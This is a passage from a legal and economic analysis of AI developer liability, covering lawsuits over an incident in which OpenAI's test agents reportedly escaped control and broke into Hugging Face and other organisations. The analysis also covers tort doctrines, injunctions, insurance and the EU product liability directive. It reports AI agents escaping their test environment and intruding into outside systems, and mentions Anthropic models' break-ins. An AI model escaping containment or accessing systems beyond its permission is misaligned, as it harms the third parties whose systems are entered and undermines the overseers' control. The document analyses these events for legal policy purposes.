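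In August, a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and warned in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it might have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws. Alabama followed with a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. Some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. OpenAI replied that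 the suit appeared to single it out over a problem "that's been identified by every major AI lab" (Bot Mutiny, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026).

California bases its case on unfair competition and public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as clean air or a usable road. The state has to show that the interference affects a considerable number of people, but not that OpenAI sold anything or damaged the state's own property. OpenAI can answer that the known victims are particular organisations. The state would reply that every computer connected to the internet is at risk while the tests continue.

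The state is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. The maximum would be $200,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million people who had read a misleading statement about safety. California courts have been willing to count violations broadly. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, counting individual communications as violations.

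An injunction could slow development more directly than damages. Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June, asked a court on 28 September to temporarily stop the company from developing models without independent oversight. If the court agreed, a judge would decide when training could continue, which is close to the approval process that Sacks opposes.

### Which claims fit an unreleased model

**Strict product liability** fits badly because it applies only to companies that sell or otherwise distribute a product. The injured person can be a bystander, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with defective brakes. But OpenAI had never supplied its prototype to anyone. Hugging Face could point out that GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but the version that attacked it was running inside OpenAI with safeguards removed. OpenAI built that version for a test, so a court would probably treat the claim as one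 about how OpenAI conducted the test.

**Negligence** fits much better. OpenAI chose to run models without some of their safeguards, even though it knew the models could hack and its staff had already seen agents get out. There is no outside criminal whose act could be a superseding cause. In California, OpenAI also cannot defend itself just by saying that the agents acted autonomously, although it may still dispute what was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues described a similar hypothetical case in 2024, in which a computer worm escapes from a company's test and damages machines around the world. They thought it plausible that the company would be liable under existing law.

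Hugging Face's difficulty would be recovering the cost of rebuilding servers and investigating the intrusion. OpenAI could argue that the economic loss rule bars the claim because the hardware still worked. Hugging Face has a good answer, since the agents entered its machines and altered what was on them, unlike a gas leak that only kept customers away. OpenAI could also ask the jury to assign Hugging Face part of the blame because of flaws in its security.

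**Trespass to chattels**, an old tort that covers interference with someone's movable property, may help with that problem because courts have applied it to computers. But the interference has to do some harm. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against Hamidi, a former employee who sent thousands of unwelcome emails to Intel's staff, because the emails neither damaged the company's computers nor stopped them from working properly. An intruder that takes over servers and forces the owner to rebuild them has a weaker defence than Hamidi had.

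The tort also requires an intentional act, and it isn't clear whose intention would count. If an employee breaks into a computer for an employer, the law can treat the employee's act as the company's. An AI agent is not an employee or a legal person, so courts would probably treat it as a tool and ask what the people running it intended. OpenAI's staff intended the agents to attack a test environment, not Hugging Face, and carelessness about where a tool might go is not intent.

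**The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act**, the main federal law against hacking, poses the same difficulty in a stricter form. Its main offences require intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or intentionally causing damage by sending something such as malicious code. Victims can also sue, usually only if they lost at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. Hugging Face would probably meet that condition easily, but its claim would fail on intent unless it found evidence that people at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing and let them continue. Deliberate ignorance can sometimes count as knowledge, but only if the staff believed an attack was highly likely and took steps to avoid finding out. The statute also does not allow civil claims for negligently designed software.

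This requirement would matter more if a company saw its agents attacking someone and kept the test running to see how far they would get. Nothing published about the OpenAI or Anthropic incidents shows that anyone did this. After so many incidents, though, a person who ordered a test restarted without fixing the known fault would face much greater risk.

**Liability for abnormally dangerous activities** requires neither intent nor carelessness. Courts apply it to activities such as blasting, which are uncommon and remain very dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Testing frontier models without safeguards is uncommon. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought that frontier development could conceivably qualify, but noted that courts are reluctant to extend the doctrine to new activities. Courts also rarely apply it to objects the defendant has sold, so it applies more naturally to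 a model still inside the company than to a released one.

The main objection to strict liability comes from the plaintiffs' own negligence argument, that better isolation and monitoring would have prevented the attack. If so, reasonable care makes the activity safe enough, and strict liability is unnecessary. Judge Richard Posner used this logic in *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), refusing to impose strict liability for shipping a toxic chemical by rail because carelessness seemed to have caused the spill. The argument for strict liability would be stronger if models kept escaping from environments that experts had considered secure. OpenAI's agents escaped again after the company rebuilt part of its system, but experts could reasonably say that the rebuilt system was still not good enough.

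### How these cases would probably end

The hospital would probably lose more often than it won. A judge in a state that follows New York's approach to gun makers could dismiss the case before the hospital saw any of the developer's internal documents. In California or Pennsylvania, the hospital would have a reasonable chance of reaching a jury if it could identify a specific safeguard the developer left out and show that the attacker had no equally good alternative model. Even then, it might recover only for damaged systems. A case over a patient's death would be considerably stronger, because the economic loss rule would not apply to the family's claim and jurors would understand the harm more easily.

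Hugging Face would probably win a negligence claim against OpenAI, at least for the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, though a settlement is more likely than a judgment. Claims that depend on intent would probably fail on the facts published so far, and strict liability is unlikely under either doctrine. The victims of Anthropic's models have a similar claim, but it is also unclear how Anthropic and Irregular would divide the damages.

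Appeals courts have not yet settled whether a developer owes a duty to strangers harmed by a model's user, whether corrupted data counts as property, or whose knowledge matters when an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. They can decide these questions only if victims sue. Hugging Face has until about July 2028 to bring a claim under the federal hacking law, but it has been working with OpenAI since the attack, and OpenAI has given it access to cyber defence models that are not available to everyone. Such a victim may reasonably prefer a good relationship with the developer to a precedent that would help other victims.

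## Whether the prospect of damages would slow a developer

A developer that expects to pay heavy damages for going fast may slow down without an antitrust waiver or an approval process. It may do so long before courts decide what developers owe the victims of their models, which may take years. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wanted liability for this sort of reason. In a 17 September post quoted in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026), he complained that AI companies were asking for an antitrust exemption "as a reward" and proposed making them liable for what their bots do.

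### Damages in the two-company game

In the earlier game between companies A and B, liability lowers each payoff for going fast by *D*, the extra amount a company expects to pay in damages because it did not slow down.

| | B slows | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 12, B gets 12 | A gets 3, B gets 14 − *D* |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 14 − *D*, B gets 3 | A gets 8 − *D*, B gets 8 − *D* |

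The thresholds for *D* are the same as those for the bonus in the race to the top. When *D* is between 2 and 5, mutual restraint is stable once it exists, but each company will still race if it expects the other to. When *D* is above 5, each company slows down whatever the other does.

This is the best case for Sacks's position. Each company makes its own decision, so there is no agreement for an antitrust plaintiff to challenge, and no official has to judge whether a model is safe. Liability also burdens a company with a safe model very little, unlike a fixed wait.

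The case depends on all the companies facing a similar *D*. Suppose A is rich and expects damages of 6, while B would go bankrupt early in any serious lawsuit and expects to pay only 1. A slows down and gets 3. B goes fast and gets 13, more than the 12 it would get by slowing, so the effect of liability is to put the company less able to pay for an accident in the lead.

### One release

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out the general conditions under which liability controls a risk better than regulation. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a journal published in 1984, identified four: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), turns ability to pay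 and the chance of escape into a formula. A company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, so as to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*).

Here *x* is what the company spends on preventing accidents, and *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises. If held liable, the company pays the harm *h* or its total assets *y*, whichever is smaller. Shavell defines *q* as the chance that victims sue, but for AI it makes sense to include the chance that they win. Society would prefer the company to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. The company has an incentive to do this if it is certain to pay and can afford the whole loss.

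Suppose a developer has a finished model with a 0.5% chance of causing $500 billion of harm if released now. Delaying release to add safeguards would cost the developer $1 billion and halve that chance. The delay would reduce expected harm by 0.0025 × $500 billion, or $1.25 billion, for a net gain to society of $250 million. These figures are invented, but the harm is on the scale Amodei fears.

| Chance that the developer has to pay | Most it can pay | Expected damages the delay saves it | Does it wait? |
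|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $500 billion or more | $1.25 billion | Yes |
| 40% | $500 billion or more | $500 million | No |
| 100% | $50 billion | $125 million | No |
| 40% | $50 billion | $50 million | No |

The 40% could reflect all the obstacles a hospital would face in suing over a cyberattack. Even a developer with unlimited money would wait only if it had at least an 80% chance of having to pay. A developer with $50 billion and a 40% chance of paying would accept any safeguard that was as effective as waiting and cost less than $50 million. Liability might therefore persuade it to install a filter costing $20 million, but not to accept a delay costing $1 billion.

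Liability works better against smaller and more frequent harms. If the model instead had a 25% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, the expected harm would still be $2.5 billion, but a developer with $50 billion could pay for all of it. Halving the chance of harm would save that developer ten times as much as in the last row of the table. That would be enough to make it wait if its chance of having to pay were 80%, but not if it were 40%.

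Fines under existing law hardly change these sums. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, noted that California's SB 53 caps financial penalties at $1 million.

### How much the developers could pay

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it would owe. Anthropic would not be judgment-proof against a $50 billion claim, because it had about $131 billion in hand before its share sale and raised another $81 billion from the sale. If victims could collect all $212 billion, and Anthropic had a 40% chance of having to pay, the delay would save it $212 million, still only about a fifth of what the delay would cost. Victims might collect much less, because Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, and in a bankruptcy its suppliers would compete with them for what was left.

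Google's parent, Alphabet, reported net assets of about $325 billion and a profit of $100 billion in its annual report for 2024. Meta reported net assets of about $183 billion and a profit of $62 billion. These companies could pay more than their net assets because they can borrow or sell new shares, and their shareholders also stand to lose future profits. Alphabet might well survive a $500 billion judgment. For such a company, the chance of having to pay matters more than the limit on what it can pay. OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its operating loss in a recent quarter was larger than its revenue, so a large judgment could leave it dependent on new money from investors.

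Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company, but that many start-ups could not. To his surprise, he also concluded that the race for market share distorted developers' decisions more than their inability to pay did. He thought Altman and Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. That is a guess about two people, but it raises a difficulty for the formula, because a chief executive who believes that the winner of the race will decide humanity's future may not care much about an expected loss of $500 million.

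Once a company faces certain bankruptcy, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants much stronger liability for AI, made this point in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, using the example of a system that kills a million people. Ramakrishnan explained in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a developer that has already caused a ruinous accident may even take new risks while the lawsuits proceed, because it has little left to lose and only a huge success could save it.

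### Negligence and strict liability

The calculations so far assume strict liability, under which the developer may have to pay whether or not it waited. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care should owe nothing. Waiting counts as reasonable care in the example under the Hand formula, because it costs $1 billion and prevents $1.25 billion of expected harm. If courts agreed, waiting would remove all of the developer's expected liability instead of half. A developer with $50 billion would then save $100 million in expected liability, and one that could pay the damages in full would save $1 billion, the same amount the delay costs.

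Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, therefore prefers negligence for the largest harms. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion choosing between two ways to release a model. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion under one and $5 trillion under the other. Under strict liability, a disaster would bankrupt the developer either way, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful. Ramakrishnan adds that the company's lawyers could use this argument against colleagues who wanted to hurry.

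Negligence liability would slow a developer only if courts accept that reasonable care can require holding a model back. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil argued that existing law does not treat a decision not to build or deploy a system as a reasonable precaution. A victim would have to identify some other precaution the developer should have taken, and there may be none if nobody knows how to make the model safe. Weil wants strict liability largely for this reason.

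Ramakrishnan replies that a company can be negligent just by selling something too dangerous. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug maker breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. He seems right about a model with a specific known danger. Weil's doubt is harder to answer when a plaintiff complains that a developer is improving its models too fast in general. A jury could compare releasing a model in March with releasing a safer version in June, but it would have no obvious way to decide how fast AI should progress.

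### Who knows the risk, and what each system costs

Of Shavell's four conditions, knowledge seems to favour liability most, because a developer usually understands its own model better than officials do. But Shavell's basic analysis assumes that companies know how much risk they create. In an extension, the regulator knows something about the danger that companies do not. Companies that underestimate the harm then take too little care, even if they can pay for all of it. Underestimating the chance of an accident has the same effect. If managers in the example think that chance is 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the delay looks worth only $125 million to them, even if they are certain to be held fully liable. Trout suspects that the optimistic founders of a young industry often make this kind of mistake.

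Liability can also discourage developers from testing for risks, because plaintiffs can use a company's own test results against it. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying in AI because so few people outside the companies can investigate the risks. He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that failed to hire independent investigators, or make its directors personally liable after a catastrophe. He doubts these changes would be enough.

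But developers have not generally kept quiet in 2026. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models even though two of the victims had not noticed them. Its safety policy, concern for its reputation or fear of being caught later may have outweighed the risk that disclosure would help plaintiffs.

Liability is cheaper to run in one respect, since an agency has to examine models that never cause harm, while courts act only when someone sues. Once someone does, the process is expensive. The legal-reform arm of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which campaigns against litigation, estimated that only 53 cents of each dollar spent on the American tort system in 2020 reached the people making claims. Running costs are probably the least important condition, however, because there are only a few frontier developers to supervise, and even a generously staffed agency would cost little compared with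 a delay worth $1 billion.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil accepts that a court cannot collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer, let alone one that destroys the legal system. He would make the developer pay earlier, when it causes a smaller accident that reveals the same danger. The victim would receive compensation for the actual loss, plus punitive damages reflecting the much larger harm the developer had risked causing.

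In the example, a developer with $50 billion could not pay the other $450 billion of a $500 billion disaster. At a 0.5% chance of disaster, the expected unpaid loss is $2.25 billion. Suppose the model also has a 10% chance of causing a near miss for which a victim sues and wins. A punitive award of $22.5 billion in that case would make the developer's expected punitive payment equal to the expected unpaid loss. If the delay also halved the chance of a near miss, it would save the developer $1.125 billion in expected punitive damages, which is more than the delay costs, so the developer would wait.

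The attack on Hugging Face is the kind of incident Weil has in mind, because the known damage was small, but the same faults in a stronger model might cause far more. His proposal would also give a victim like Hugging Face much more reason to sue.

Weil expects this change to need legislation, because punitive damages currently require malicious or reckless conduct and no precedent bases them on harm that never happened. The Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages would satisfy due process. If the near miss cost its victim $10 million, an award of $22.5 billion would be 2,250 times the damage. The Court also held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, and Weil's award would punish the developer for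 injuries that nobody had suffered.

The proposal also depends on near misses happening. Weil conceded in reply to a reader that it would not work well if developers expected few warnings before a disaster. He also recognised that a company might learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one. To discourage this, he would make the award depend heavily on how closely the two risks are connected. A court would need expert evidence on that connection, and the experts might disagree by a factor of ten.

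Even perfect liability would leave a gap in developers' incentives, because they would pay damages for the harm they cause but receive nothing for the harm they help others avoid. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil pointed out that safety research is partly a public good. If one company discovers how to align models and publishes the method, its rivals benefit too.

### Compulsory insurance and a common fund

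Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance before training or deploying advanced models, with more coverage for models with more dangerous abilities. An insurer that thought the risk too high could refuse, or charge more than the developer was willing to pay. The decision to proceed would then depend partly on a company with no stake in winning the race. The requirement could also affect training, which ordinary liability rarely does until something goes wrong, although the insurer would have to price the risk of a model that did not yet exist.

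The available insurance is small compared with the possible harm. Trout considers $20 billion the commercial limit. If the developer in the example added that to its own $50 billion, the delay would save $70 million in expected damages instead of $50 million. An insurer would mainly influence the developer through its conditions, such as requiring outside tests. Insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for its mistakes, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's checks more than make up for that.

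Insurers have been moving to exclude AI risks from their policies. Trout reported in 2025 that brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the losses AI had caused so far, such as those from false answers and copyright claims, but that few policies mentioned AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, then prepared optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, available from January 2026. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusion.

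Some start-ups, by contrast, now offer AI cover or help other insurers to price it, according to a post published by the Institute for Law & AI. They include Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs Trout. Reluctant insurers can also improve safety. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers in the 2010s with helping to make multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, standard. That precaution was cheap, however, and insurers could easily check whether a customer had it, whereas slowing development is expensive and hard to check.

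The new exclusions matter less for catastrophes, which insurers hardly covered before. Trout found that standard policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. He would make insurance compulsory for the leading developers, but only for catastrophes, and ideally through one mutual insurer that they owned together. With no competitors, that insurer would not need to relax its conditions to win customers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer that it owned alone, because the company would still bear the risk.

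Insurance is unlikely to make companies bear the costs they cause unless the law makes them liable for those costs, according to comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* published by the Institute for Law & AI (2025). The comments give their writers' own views, not the institute's.

Nuclear power offers a precedent for a common fund. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator buys about $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. The act caps the industry's liability at that level, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any further loss. Kierans and colleagues noted that the cap speeds up compensation but does not limit the harm. They also noted that an operator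 remains liable if its inadequate security allows outsiders to cause an accident. The same rule for AI would remove much of the dispute over whether a developer is liable when criminals use its model.

A $16 billion fund would compensate many victims but would give the developer in the example little reason to wait. Even if payment were certain, the delay would reduce the fund's expected payout by only $40 million, saving five equal contributors $8 million each. The fund would, however, give each company a reason to check on its rivals, because it would have to pay for their accidents. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another. AI developers could do the same, but if they used the fund to set how fast each of them could proceed, they would face the antitrust problem again.

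### Evidence from medicine, implants and light aircraft

Much of the evidence on whether liability changes behaviour comes from studies of doctors. In 1996, the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan compared elderly heart patients in states that had limited malpractice claims with similar patients elsewhere, before and after the reforms. Reforms that directly reduced doctors' liability lowered hospital spending by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. In 2019, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared patients in American military hospitals who could sue over their treatment with active-duty service members, who could not. Care cost about 5% less for patients who could not sue, with no measurable worsening of their health.

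These results suggest that doctors respond to liability, but some of the response is wasted on tests and treatments that protect the doctor more than the patient. Liability may still improve safety. Bernard Black and Zenon Zabinski studied five states that capped certain malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005, and found that preventable injuries in hospitals then increased compared with other states. Most doctors have insurance that pays nearly all of an award, so their incentives differ from those of a developer paying from its own funds.

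Medical implants are a closer comparison because the question was whether companies would develop new products at all. Around 1990, after a maker of jaw implants had gone bankrupt, injured patients sued its materials suppliers, which were much larger and had money to pay damages. Some suppliers then stopped selling to implant makers. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of implants fell by roughly a third compared with other medical devices. Liability can therefore slow innovation considerably by driving away suppliers. If courts allowed claims against the suppliers of AI chips or cloud computing, those suppliers might also refuse to deal with a developer they considered reckless.

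American production of light aircraft fell even more steeply, from about 17,800 planes in 1978 to about 900 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of liability. In 1994 Congress barred most claims over planes more than 18 years old, and Cessna then resumed production. Fuel prices, tax changes and a large stock of used planes also reduced sales, so liability was probably only part of the reason.

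Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used the 18-year limit to test how liability affects safety. In 2012, they reported that a plane became less likely to have an accident once it passed the limit and its maker was no longer liable. They attribute this to owners and pilots taking more care when they could no longer expect to sue the manufacturer. Users of AI may also take more care when they bear the losses, but a stranger whose computer an AI agent attacks has no such control over the risk.

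In all these industries, liability had a clearer effect on how much companies or doctors did than on safety. This gives some support to the idea that liability could slow the release of AI models. But doctors, implant makers and aircraft makers could estimate their costs from a regular flow of claims, while frontier developers have no past claims from which to estimate the cost of a disaster that has never happened.

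Lawsuits also influence companies through publicity. Ramakrishnan cites research on car recalls in which private lawsuits helped uncover defects, and studies suggesting that harm to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it pays. Reputational harm could matter to developers that sell to cautious businesses, and it is not limited by what a company can afford to pay in the same way as damages are.

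### Kessler's carmakers

Andy Kessler, a columnist for the *Wall Street Journal*, believes that liability is already slowing AI in cars. Drivers must keep watching the road in a Level 2 system, but in a Level 3 system they may look away if they stay ready to take over. Kessler wrote in *The Real AI Fear* (2026) that BMW and Mercedes had won approval for Level 3 driving in Germany but paused their rollouts in 2026 in favour of Level 2. Both companies cited costs, but Kessler was convinced that the real reason was liability, because a court would probably blame the driver for a Level 2 crash and the carmaker for a Level 3 crash.

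This is an inference about motives, and he offered no statement or document from either company to support it. Liability may well be one of the costs they meant, but other explanations are plausible. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Car Makers Take a Dangerous Turn* recounts that Google abandoned a Level 3 approach years ago because test drivers stopped paying attention and took many seconds to regain control. A carmaker could reject such a system as unsafe even if it never expected to pay for a crash. The legal difference may also be less clear than Kessler assumes. Changing Lanes used to cite Mercedes as a company that accepted liability for its Level 3 system, but no longer does, according to its article *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*.

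Even if Kessler is right, the carmakers kept selling driver assistance. They went back to a version that left more responsibility with the driver. An AI developer could similarly require users to approve everything an agent does, knowing that most would approve without reading. This might reduce the developer's liability more than it reduces the danger.

### Damages that come too late

The longer a company expects to wait before paying damages, the less the threat of paying influences it. Van der Merwe and colleagues observed that a tort claim can take several years, or even decades, to go from filing to final judgment. If a company discounts future costs by 10% a year, $50 billion due in six years counts as about $28 billion today. Interest on the award may make up some of the difference. Managers may also care less than the company does, because they could leave and sell their shares before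 the judgment.

Weil noted that courts cannot announce in advance how they will treat a new kind of case. If AI improved very quickly, the first lawsuits might not end in time for developers to learn what to expect, so he wants legislatures to set the rules beforehand. A developer might also hope that a powerful enough model would make it so rich, or so important to the government, that no court would ruin it.

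### Injunctions and the Public Citizen suit

A judge can sometimes act before harm occurs by issuing an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A company that disobeys can face heavy penalties for contempt of court. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction early in a case to prevent harm before the trial.

To get a preliminary injunction in federal court, a plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the injunction serves the public interest. The Supreme Court applied this test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), when it lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar, which environmental groups said injured whales. It held that a possibility of irreparable harm was not enough. This makes it hard to get an injunction to prevent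 a rare catastrophe. A 0.5% chance of $500 billion of harm has an expected cost of $2.5 billion, but the plaintiff could not show that the harm will probably happen.

California's state courts are more flexible. A judge weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer before trial, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker one on the other. But a private plaintiff normally has to provide security for the losses a wrongly granted preliminary injunction would cause. If stopping five developers cost them billions of dollars, a nonprofit might be unable to provide that security. The state is exempt from this requirement, which gives California an advantage in its suit against OpenAI.

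The consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. The nonprofits asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. They cite the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, and they rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices but does not provide for damages.

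The nonprofits first have to show that they lost money or property, as LASST does in its suit over Hugging Face, and then connect the practice they want to stop with a breach of the law. The break-ins by AI agents may have been unlawful, which would support an order to isolate tests properly. But no law generally forbids training a more capable model, so to win a complete halt the plaintiffs would probably have to persuade the judge that frontier development is itself unfair. California courts can also deny relief under this law if granting it would require them to settle complex economic policy that belongs to legislators or regulators, and a judge asked to set the pace of an entire industry might well deny it for that reason.

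A narrow order about testing is therefore much more likely than a halt. If the plaintiffs did win a halt, it would bind all five companies and give them the coordinated slowdown that antitrust law makes hard for them to arrange. It would also come close to the approval process that Sacks opposes, as would the order Florida wants against OpenAI.

### Training, foreign rivals and open-weight models

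The prospect of damages discourages release much more than training. Release exposes millions of people to a model, and any of them may become a plaintiff. A model in training can harm outsiders only if something escapes, such as the model itself or a stolen copy of its weights, and their claims would usually have to rest on negligence. A developer can therefore reduce its expected damages by postponing release while it keeps training and uses the withheld model to build the next one. The public would see slower progress, but recursive self-improvement could continue without slowing. It might even accelerate if the developer moved computing power from customers to research.

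Liability also affects American developers more than foreign ones. An American court can usually hear a claim against a Chinese company that sells its model in the United States and causes harm there. But the victim may find few assets in the country to seize, and Chinese courts have only occasionally enforced American judgments, so a Chinese developer may face a *D* close to zero. If damages did slow American companies for a long time, Bessent's objection that China would not pause would apply to damages as well as to a pause imposed by law.

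Liability is even harder to apply to open-weight models, because a victim may never discover which model an attacker used. A large company such as Meta could pay damages if a court found it negligent for publishing a dangerous model, but a small laboratory could not. Courts might also become more tolerant of such releases over time. Ramakrishnan argues that once powerful hacking abilities are common, publishing another model with them could help defenders more than attackers.

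The spread of open-weight models would reduce the pressure on other developers too, because they could more easily argue that an attacker had alternatives. A developer's expected damages are therefore likely to be highest while it is ahead of everyone else, which is also when it can most easily wait.

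## New statutes that widen liability

Legislators can raise a developer's expected damages by making claims against it easier to win. The European Union has done this for claims by individuals. In the United States, members of both parties have proposed bills with the same aim, but Congress has passed none of them.

### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law that did not make clear whether software was a product. Liability remains strict, so the injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage.

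The directive covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December. A model released earlier stays under the 1985 law unless its developer changes it so much that it counts as a new product. Unless product-safety rules set a different test, the change must alter the product's purpose, type or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and add to the danger. An update that let an ordinary chatbot operate computers might qualify.

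Member states must write the directive into their own law by 9 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It is unclear how many of the 27 will be ready. A delay would matter to victims because, under *Faccini Dori* (1994), a person cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. A victim in a country that misses the deadline could ask a court to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, or seek compensation from the state.

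**Software** is a product under the directive even if people use it over the internet, so OpenAI could not escape liability in Europe by calling ChatGPT a service. But information is not a product, and the preamble gives the content of e-books as an example. A developer could argue that a dangerous answer is only information, which would revive the dispute in *Garcia* over design and content. A European victim has a good reply, because under the preamble a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is liable for behaviour that causes harm.

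**The possible defendants** include the model's developer and any company that built the model into its own product. If a defect in the model made that product defective, the victim can recover the whole loss from either company. If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative. Either may have assets in Europe, but a foreign model that people download directly may have no importer or representative.

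A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements and how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. A manufacturer cannot make a dangerous product acceptable just by listing its dangers. A better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so a developer can improve a filter without conceding that the earlier one was inadequate.

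Manufacturers are generally not liable for defects that arise after a product goes on sale, but they are if the cause is software they still control. A developer that runs a model on its own computers keeps that control. It can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the model. This defence may work if the defect was an ability that surprised the whole field, but not if other researchers had already described the danger. Member states can remove the defence for particular types of product.

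### Evidence and presumptions

Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. American plaintiffs already have broad rights to a defendant's documents, but in much of Europe this will be a considerable change. The court must presume that the product was defective if any of the following is true:

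- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- The product obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. In complicated cases where proof is excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely for the court to presume it. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

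In the earlier example, a filter had a 45% chance of preventing the harm. An American plaintiff with no better evidence would normally lose. Under the directive's rule for complicated cases, a European court might find for the claimant if it thought 45% was enough to make the causal link "likely", a word the directive does not define.

### Attacks by a third party

A criminal's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability under the directive, so the developer cannot argue that the attack was a superseding cause. The developer also has to cover the attacker's share of the loss, whereas in Texas it might pay only its own. The court can still reduce the award if the victim was careless, for example by not installing a security update that the manufacturer supplied.

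But the victim must first show that the model was defective. The preamble's example is a hacker who exploits a vulnerability in the product itself, such as a smart lock with poor security. When a criminal asks a model to write attack software, the vulnerability is usually in the victim's computer, and the model has done what its user asked. The victim would have to persuade the court that the public is entitled to expect the model to refuse. This is easier if the criminal used a well-known trick to get past the model's safeguards, because the weakness in those safeguards is similar to the lock's poor security.

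The directive may also cover some models that a company never releases. It counts a company that makes a product for its own use as a manufacturer, and liability can begin when the company first uses the product commercially in the EU. A developer that tested a model in Dublin might therefore be liable if the model escaped. A developer that tested it in California would argue that it had not used the model in Europe, even if the model then attacked European computers.

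### What a hacked company or consumer could recover

Only individuals can claim under the directive, although someone else, such as an insurer that has paid them, can take over their claim. The table applies where a court has found a model defective and linked the defect to a cyberattack.

| Victim | Loss | Can the victim recover it under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Company that owns a hospital | Ruined scanner, corrupted records and lost revenue | No, because the victim is a company |
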